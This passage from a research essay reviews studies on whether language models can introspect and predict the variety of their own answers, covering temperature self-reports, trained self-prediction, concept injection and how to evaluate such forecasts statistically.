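The measured shares come from samples, so even a perfect forecaster couldn't match them exactly. If *V* is the variance of the true shares across prompts and *E* is the variance that sampling adds, the highest expected correlation between forecasts and measured shares is about √(*V*/(*V* + *E*)). If the true shares have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across prompts, this maximum is at least 0.95 with fifty answers per prompt, but it can be as low as 0.70 with five.

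Zeng and colleagues tested whether models could predict their own accuracy, using five samples per question. In one example, the model chose the same wrong option all five times, so its accuracy was zero and its answers didn't vary. Its accuracy would also have been zero if it had switched between wrong options, so a model that can predict its accuracy can't necessarily predict how much its answers vary.

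The evaluator should report both the average error and the correlation. In an invented example, the measured modal shares for four prompts are 80, 60, 40 and 20%.

| Source of the prediction | Predictions (%) | Average error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 20 points | undefined |
| The model, about itself | 95, 85, 75, 65 | 30 points | 1.00 |
| Another model, about this one | 90, 70, 60, 50 | 17.5 points | 0.98 |
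| A reader who has seen ten answers per prompt | 80, 50, 50, 20 | 5 points | 0.95 |

The model ranks the prompts perfectly, but another model also does, and its estimates are less accurate than a constant guess. Someone who saw only the correlation of 1.00 would credit the model with self-knowledge it may not have. A real test needs many more prompts. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85, and showing that the model predicts itself better than another model does probably requires more.

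An evaluator could also ask the model for the probability of each idea and measure the total variation distance between those probabilities and the frequencies in the sampled answers. Even if a model correctly predicts two ideas at 50% each, sampling error will make the distance average 0.12 with ten answers. Arabi and colleagues correct for this in their sampling tests by subtracting the error a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws.

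### Two definitions of introspection

How much the comparison with outsiders matters depends on what counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model that helped cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it couldn't have done, so they attributed the description to imitation of human writers.

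Comșa and Shanahan judged Gemini's reports about its temperature differently. At a low temperature, Gemini correctly estimated that the setting was low and cited its consistent, focused responses as evidence. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting had shaped the text and the model had used the text to answer. At a high temperature, Gemini did not answer the same question accurately.

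*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this definition is too weak. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who looks at the thermometer. The paper proposes that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any available to a third party with the same amount of computation or less. The paper calls this advantage privileged self-access. The process can still make mistakes.

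A model that draws fifty of its own answers and counts the rivers arguably introspects by Comșa and Shanahan's definition, because its output distribution caused the answers it counts. It doesn't introspect by Song and colleagues' definition, because anyone could do the same count with the same computation. An evaluator who only wants an accurate figure needn't choose between the definitions. Privileged self-access matters to someone who hopes to avoid sampling, because if the model lacks it, sampling with the same computation would be at least as accurate.

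Limiting the outside reader to the computation the model uses also suggests how many answers to show that reader. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it predicts how varied its answers are, the outside reader could use roughly the same computation to draw 25 metaphors of 40 tokens each. When the true modal share is 50%, an estimate from 25 answers is off by about 8 percentage points on average, leaving aside the work of sorting them. The model's prediction would have to be more accurate than that. If the model replies with only a number, the same computation would give the outside reader one metaphor at most, so the standard is much easier to meet.

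*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) sets the stricter condition that an outsider who knows only the model's inputs and outputs can't reliably recover the quantity. Variety can't meet this condition, since anyone with enough outputs can measure it.

### Reports of temperature

Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. Each of the nine prompts asked for a sentence, a factual sentence or a crazy sentence, and its subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). The researchers ran each prompt three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for 567 runs per model.

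At almost any temperature setting, all four models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a crazy sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. Three of them also reported "high" more often for sentences about the fictional creatures than for sentences about elephants. The models were apparently judging how unusual the sentence was, which depended more on the request than on the temperature.

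The researchers then had all four models judge the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, in separate conversations that included the original request. Accuracy was no better than chance, whether a model judged its own sentences or another model's. The original self-reports were no more accurate.

This is good evidence that these models can't report their temperature reliably, but temperature is especially hard for a model to report. The decoder applies it outside the network, and one sentence contains little evidence of it. Some of the self-reports may also have been less accurate because the models wrote them at high temperatures. A network computes its token probabilities itself, so models might still be able to report them.

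Even an accurate temperature report wouldn't tell an evaluator how varied the answers are, since that also depends on the prompt.

### Predicting its own answers

The strongest evidence that models can predict themselves comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues' *Looking Inward* (2024). The researchers asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether a number would be even or what the second letter of a word would be, without writing out any reasoning. Before any fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common result. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same kind and number of examples. The table shows accuracy on new tasks.

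| Model whose answers are being predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when another model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage holds in both directions, so a difference in capability can't explain it. GPT-4o's predictions about Llama hardly improved after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap either.

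The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, its predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so the predictions had evidently changed at least partly in line with the behaviour.

One part of the study comes close to a test of variety. Binder and colleagues drew 20 answers to each of 1,000 prompts at a temperature of 1 and compared the frequency of each property with the probability the model had given it. Suppose that a model, when asked for an animal, answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When asked for the second letter of its answer, it should give "a" a probability of 70%. For Llama, the average error on second letters in an animal task fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training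 on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 with the control training. The training examples contained only the model's most likely answers, so they did not directly show how often it would give others.

This is a prediction of a distribution, but of letters instead of ideas. In the example, two answers share a second letter 58% of the time and name the same animal 46% of the time. The trained models also failed on longer answers, where they did no better than always guessing the most common value when they predicted the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. The last failure matters for variety because a model that can't predict its main character's name better than this probably can't predict how often the name will recur.

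Binder and colleagues suggest that the models internally simulate the start of an answer and then work out the property, which would explain why short answers are easier. They also point out that anyone who wants to know what a model would do in such a case can run it.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a self-advantage could also arise without any special access, because a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model. They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. For pairs of sentences, they compared the probability a model assigned to each sentence with its answer when asked which one was better. After they controlled for similarity between the models, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched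 those of a near-identical model. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result.

These models had no training in self-prediction, so the result doesn't refute Binder and colleagues' findings. It does show that the other model in the protocol should be the closest available relative of the one being tested. If that relative predicts the variety of the tested model's answers as well as the tested model does, the self-prediction may still be useful, but it isn't evidence of privileged self-access.

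In March 2026, Naphade and colleagues reported a self-advantage in models without special training. In one of their four tasks, a model predicts one of the first ten words of its response. In another, it predicts how likely it is to choose each side of an ethical dilemma after reasoning, and the researchers compare these probabilities with ten of its reasoned answers. Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). The researchers compared models from several companies but didn't control for how similar the models were, so the objection about near-identical models applies too.

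On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions matched its reasoned choices more closely than its immediate answers did. The researchers take this as proof that the model has access to its long-term behaviour, but asking about a later choice may simply lead it to consider the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of a Qwen model suggests this, because asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the text. Asking the model what a thoughtful person would choose would have been a useful control.

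Blandfort and Pawar (September 2026) found that models' predictions about themselves matched their own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour. The average correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 when the models had seen the exact test items. Averaging the other models' measured behaviour, without consulting the model itself, gave a correlation of 0.53 with its behaviour. When a model received its own results on other test conditions, its predictions reached 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when predicting that model from the same record. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that self-descriptions are mostly generic descriptions of AI assistants.

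A plain self-report added nothing detectable to the average of the other models. Predictions from models that had seen the items added a little (a partial correlation of 0.12), though this may reflect better reading of the items rather than self-knowledge.

They also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour they had trained on, but the training changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The gains didn't carry over broadly to other evaluations.

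These findings fit with Binder and colleagues' if models can learn to predict a feature of one short answer but not a rate across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation along these lines. The network computes the feature as it produces the answer, and training can connect that computation to a report, but no single computation contains the rate. The variety of answers to one prompt falls between these cases because it involves one situation but many possible answers. A model might therefore learn to predict that variety for one-word answers but not for stories.

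### Changes made inside a model

In concept injection, researchers find the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, add it while the model is running, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought. They can check the report because they know what they added. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.1 could sometimes detect and name the concept. In one example, the concept was "all caps", and the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Some other models could also do this, but less often.

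Graders have to be strict about such replies, because an injected concept can make a model write about that concept without noticing anything. Under the rules in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model that denies an injected thought but mentions its usual thoughts about the word doesn't count as having detected the injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that a model can detect an injection without knowing what the concept is. A general sense that something is unusual would be little help in predicting how varied a model's answers will be, because the evaluator needs a specific quantity.

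Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability to report internal changes in eight open models with up to about 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered part of a model's internal activity while the model worked on an ordinary test question, then asked it whether its computation had changed. Sham trials used the same question without any alteration, so a model that always answered "yes" gained no advantage. The pooled AUC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

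A model that Ferrara had fine-tuned to report such changes was right on all 200 test trials, half of them shams, so the method can detect the ability when it exists. In two of the ordinary models, a simple classifier using the internal activity could distinguish altered runs from shams with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%, so the information was present even though the models' answers didn't reflect it.

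Qwen2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that Ferrara could score. But it was less confident after real changes than after shams, and its confidence distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.647. Similarly, a model that describes its answers as "fairly varied" for every prompt might be less confident when that is false, so a test of variety should record the model's confidence as well as its prediction and, where available, the probabilities of the possible replies.

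Ferrara's result shows that the ability isn't general. It doesn't contradict Lindsey's result, because these models are probably much smaller than Claude Opus 4.1 and not all of the changes were injected concepts.

Aoki and colleagues tested whether models could control their internal states, rather than whether they could report them. Four models repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score, which the researchers secretly calculated from the models' internal activity. In the main example, the activity shifted in the same direction whether the feedback rewarded that direction, rewarded the opposite or was random. In other settings, feedback had small and inconsistent effects.

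### What would have to extend to variety

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have asked models how varied their metaphors or other open-ended answers would be and checked the predictions against repeated samples. SelfReflect did something similar for factual questions, and Binder and colleagues did so for features of an answer, such as its letters.

The concept injection experiments are relevant here only if a model's ability to report a state that exists while it is answering extends to reporting how varied its answers would be across other conversations. Nothing in those experiments suggests that it does.

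Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports and tested whether models could use knowledge about themselves. Leading models released since early 2024 showed a limited but increasing ability to use their own confidence and anticipate their own answers. To judge how alike its answers are, a model would also have to anticipate how often other instances would answer differently.

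The games in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) come closer to testing variety across instances. Two players try either to give the same answer or to give different ones. When the prompt described the other player as an identical copy, most models agreed with themselves more often in the matching game and less often in the other. They could evidently adjust how alike their answers were, but this doesn't require knowing how alike the answers would otherwise have been, because a model could choose an obvious answer in the matching game and an obscure one in the other. Binder and colleagues also tested whether self-prediction training made models better at coordinating with copies of themselves, and found no clear improvement.

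Trained self-prediction seems the most promising route, though it would have to extend from features of short answers to the ideas in longer ones. Researchers could measure a model's modal share on several hundred prompts, fine-tune it to predict those shares, and test it on new topics. They would also train a closely related model on the same data, and measure the first model's variety again afterwards because the training might have changed it. If the first model predicted its new variety better than the related model did, that would be evidence of privileged self-access. If both did equally well, evaluators might still be able to use either model to forecast variety with little computation.
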